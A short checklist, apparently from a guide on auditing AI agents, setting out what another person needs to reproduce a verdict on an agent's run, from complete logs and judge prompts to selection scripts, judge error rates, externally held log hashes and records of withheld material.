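For another person to repeat a verdict on an agent's run, they need:

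- The exact verdict, the separate claims it depends on, and definitions of disputed terms such as "eligibility check".
- The number of runs the analyst considered, how the analyst selected them, and a list of any that are missing or excluded.
- The complete log in the form the judge read, including the system prompt and tool descriptions, with numbered events and the source of each.
- An exact quotation and event number for each citation, along with the strongest evidence found against the verdict.
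- The judge's model version, settings and full prompt, anything else it saw (such as an official score), and every answer it gave, including repeats that disagreed.
- The script that selected the logs, divided them and combined the judge's answers, with its earlier versions and stored results.
- A snapshot of the final files and databases, its time and coverage, and the commands and results of any inspection, as in the certificates from Agent-as-a-Verifier.
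- The judge's recall and false-alarm rate on labelled runs that nobody used to improve it, and the labels themselves.
- The last hash of the log, the name of the outside party that holds it, and the time that party received it.
- For anything withheld, its position and length, the reason, who decided to withhold it, and whether the verdict depends on it.
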